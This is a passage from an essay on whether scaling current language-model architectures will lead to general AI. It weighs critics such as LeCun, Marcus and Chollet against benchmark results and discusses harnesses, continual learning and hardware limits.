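In talks from 2023, LeCun also gave a mathematical argument against models that write one token at a time. If each token has a chance e of taking the answer off course, and the errors are independent and can't be undone, an answer of n tokens stays correct with probability (1 − e)^n. If e is 0.1%, 37% of 1,000-token answers would be correct, and about one in 22,000 10,000-token answers would be.

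Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, wrote in *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* (2022) that scaling laws are observations that might stop holding, and that they describe how well models predict text, not how well they understand it. He argued that neural networks need to be combined with symbolic methods, such as explicit rules and computer programs. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet defined intelligence as how efficiently a system learns new skills, given what it already knew and how much it practised. He argued that a high score alone is weak evidence of intelligence, because a developer can reach one on almost any known task with enough training data.

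Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and helped start the era of scaling, said in December 2024 that pre-training as we know it would end, because there is only one internet to learn from. A year later he told the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel that AI was moving from an age of scaling back to an age of research, though now with big computers. He complained mainly that models generalise much worse than people, who can learn to drive a car with a few hours of practice.

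Richard Sutton's essay *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) is the classic statement of the other side. Sutton, a founder of modern reinforcement learning, reviewed seventy years of AI research and found the same pattern in chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. Researchers built their own knowledge into a system, which helped for a while, and then a general method that used far more computation beat it. He wrote that search and learning are the methods that keep improving with more compute. Amodei's "Big Blob of Compute" hypothesis is similar. He thinks progress depends mostly on the amount of compute, the amount and variety of data, the length of training, and a training goal that the model can keep improving on.

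In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), Sutton and David Silver argued that imitating people can't take AI much beyond human ability, and that future systems should learn mainly from the results of their own actions over long periods. Sutton is therefore not a defender of language models. He wants a different method of learning because he thinks it will make better use of compute.

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, takes a middle position. He has said that developers should push scaling as far as it goes, because it will be at least a key part of any generally intelligent system, but that one or two more breakthroughs are probably needed. He lists continual learning, long-term planning and consistency among the things still missing.

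The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) surveyed researchers for a report published in March 2025, and 76% of the 475 respondents thought it unlikely or very unlikely that scaling up current approaches would produce artificial general intelligence. Two thirds of the respondents worked at universities, where few people train large models. The phrase "current approaches" was also vague, because reasoning models were only a few months old. Someone who thought those models were the breakthrough could have given the same answer as someone who expected the whole field to start again.

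### How the predictions have fared

Reasoning models are evidence against LeCun's argument from compounding errors. His formula is correct if errors are independent and permanent, but then a model that writes tens of thousands of tokens before answering should almost always fail. Reasoning models write that much and give better answers as a result. They detect many of their mistakes and go back to fix them.

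Chollet built a test to match his definition, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), made of small visual puzzles that each follow a new rule. For years the results seemed to support him. GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020, and GPT-4o, after an enormous increase in scale, scored only about 5% in 2024. Then OpenAI's o3 scored 76% that December within the contest's cost limit. Chollet called it a genuine breakthrough but pointed out that it hadn't come from making GPT-4 larger. Both sides could claim the result, because scaling pre-training had failed at these puzzles, as he had predicted, but a new way of training much the same kind of network solved most of them.

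Models improved faster on later tests. ARC-AGI-2, from March 2025, has harder puzzles. ARC-AGI-3, from March 2026, puts the system into small games without telling it the rules or the aim. FrontierMath Tier 4, which Epoch AI introduced in July 2025, consists of research-level mathematics problems. On all three, the best models went from close to zero to high scores within about 18 months of the test's launch, and much sooner on ARC-AGI-3. Systems of this kind can therefore solve new puzzles, work out the rules of an unfamiliar game and do advanced mathematics, contrary to arguments that they could not.

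Marcus argued in 2025 that o3 and Grok 4 vindicated him, because they do better when they can write and run programs, and a program is a symbolic method. He is partly right, since a model with a code interpreter is a hybrid of neural and symbolic methods. However, the neural network learned to write the programs by itself. Nobody had to design a new architecture to combine the two methods, and the network got better at writing programs with more training.

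### What high scores leave open

A benchmark score measures a model together with its harness, the software that feeds it the task, runs its tools and controls what it remembers. Moonshot warns that K3's output may become "highly unstable" if the harness fails to pass back the model's earlier reasoning. In Kimi's launch tests, K3 often ran in Moonshot's own harness while its competitors ran in others, so the differences in score don't come from the models alone. Critics of current architectures say the network itself has a memory limitation. If a model can solve a long game only when the harness summarises what has happened so far, engineers have worked around that limitation.

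Test scores also average over separate tasks, while many jobs require a series of dependent steps. A system that gets each step right 95% of the time will complete a twenty-step job only 36% of the time unless it can notice and correct its errors. It is harder to measure how well models do this outside tests, where no program checks the answer.

The biggest gap between the tests and the critics' claims concerns continual learning, the ability to keep acquiring skills after release. ARC-AGI-3 tests whether a model can learn a game while playing it, but the model's parameters don't change during the session, so it starts the next game as a beginner. Developers could in principle train it further on each new experience, but neural networks tend to lose old skills when trained only on new material, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. Developers work around this by giving models notes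 and longer texts to read, and by retraining them periodically. More efficient attention helps, since a model that can read a million tokens can take in months of notes about a job. Reading notes can't replace practice for a human surgeon, and no benchmark result yet shows whether it can for a model.

The scores also don't show whether the architecture stayed the same. The highest ones come from closed models whose developers no longer describe the network. These models may be ordinary Transformers, hybrids like K3, looped models or something unpublished. The results are strong evidence against the view that the whole approach had reached a dead end. But they don't show whether progress came from scale, new training methods or a changed architecture, so they don't settle whether the Transformer needs replacing.

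### Why a new architecture would still need hardware

Even a very good new architecture would have to be tested in large training runs. By the usual formula, training the Olmo hybrid took about 2.5 × 10^23 FLOP. At the speed Meta got from its chips for Llama 3.1, that is about 200,000 H100-hours, or $400,000 at $2 an hour. This is a small sum for a company but a large one for a university group, and the run used less than a tenth of the compute used for DeepSeek-V3. A developer would want evidence from much larger runs before using a new design for its next flagship model. A shortage of chips therefore limits the search for new architectures as well as their use.

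Once a new design works, developers tend to reuse the compute it saves. A design that is 2x more efficient at every scale provides about the same gain as six months of hardware growth at 4x a year. After that, everyone who has adopted the design is again limited by how many chips they can get. A design with a steeper scaling law, which *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* found for the Transformer, would favour the developers with the most compute even more.

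New learning methods could need more hardware than current ones. Learning from video means processing far more data than learning from text. A system that learns from its own actions has to run for long periods to collect experience and then train on it. Continual learning would also increase the memory needed to serve customers if the model learned something different from each of them. One copy of a model's parameters can now serve many people at once, but each customer would then need at least some parameters of their own.

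New architectures may change which hardware is scarce. K3's delta-attention layers store much less data per conversation, but Moonshot still recommends running the model on linked groups of at least 64 chips, because its 2.8 trillion parameters must be stored and its experts must exchange data quickly. GLM-5.4 instead has fewer parameters to store but does more calculation for each token. If Z.ai's claims hold up, looping would be most useful to developers that are short of memory rather than processors. Chinese chipmakers already face that shortage, and increasingly so does everyone else.
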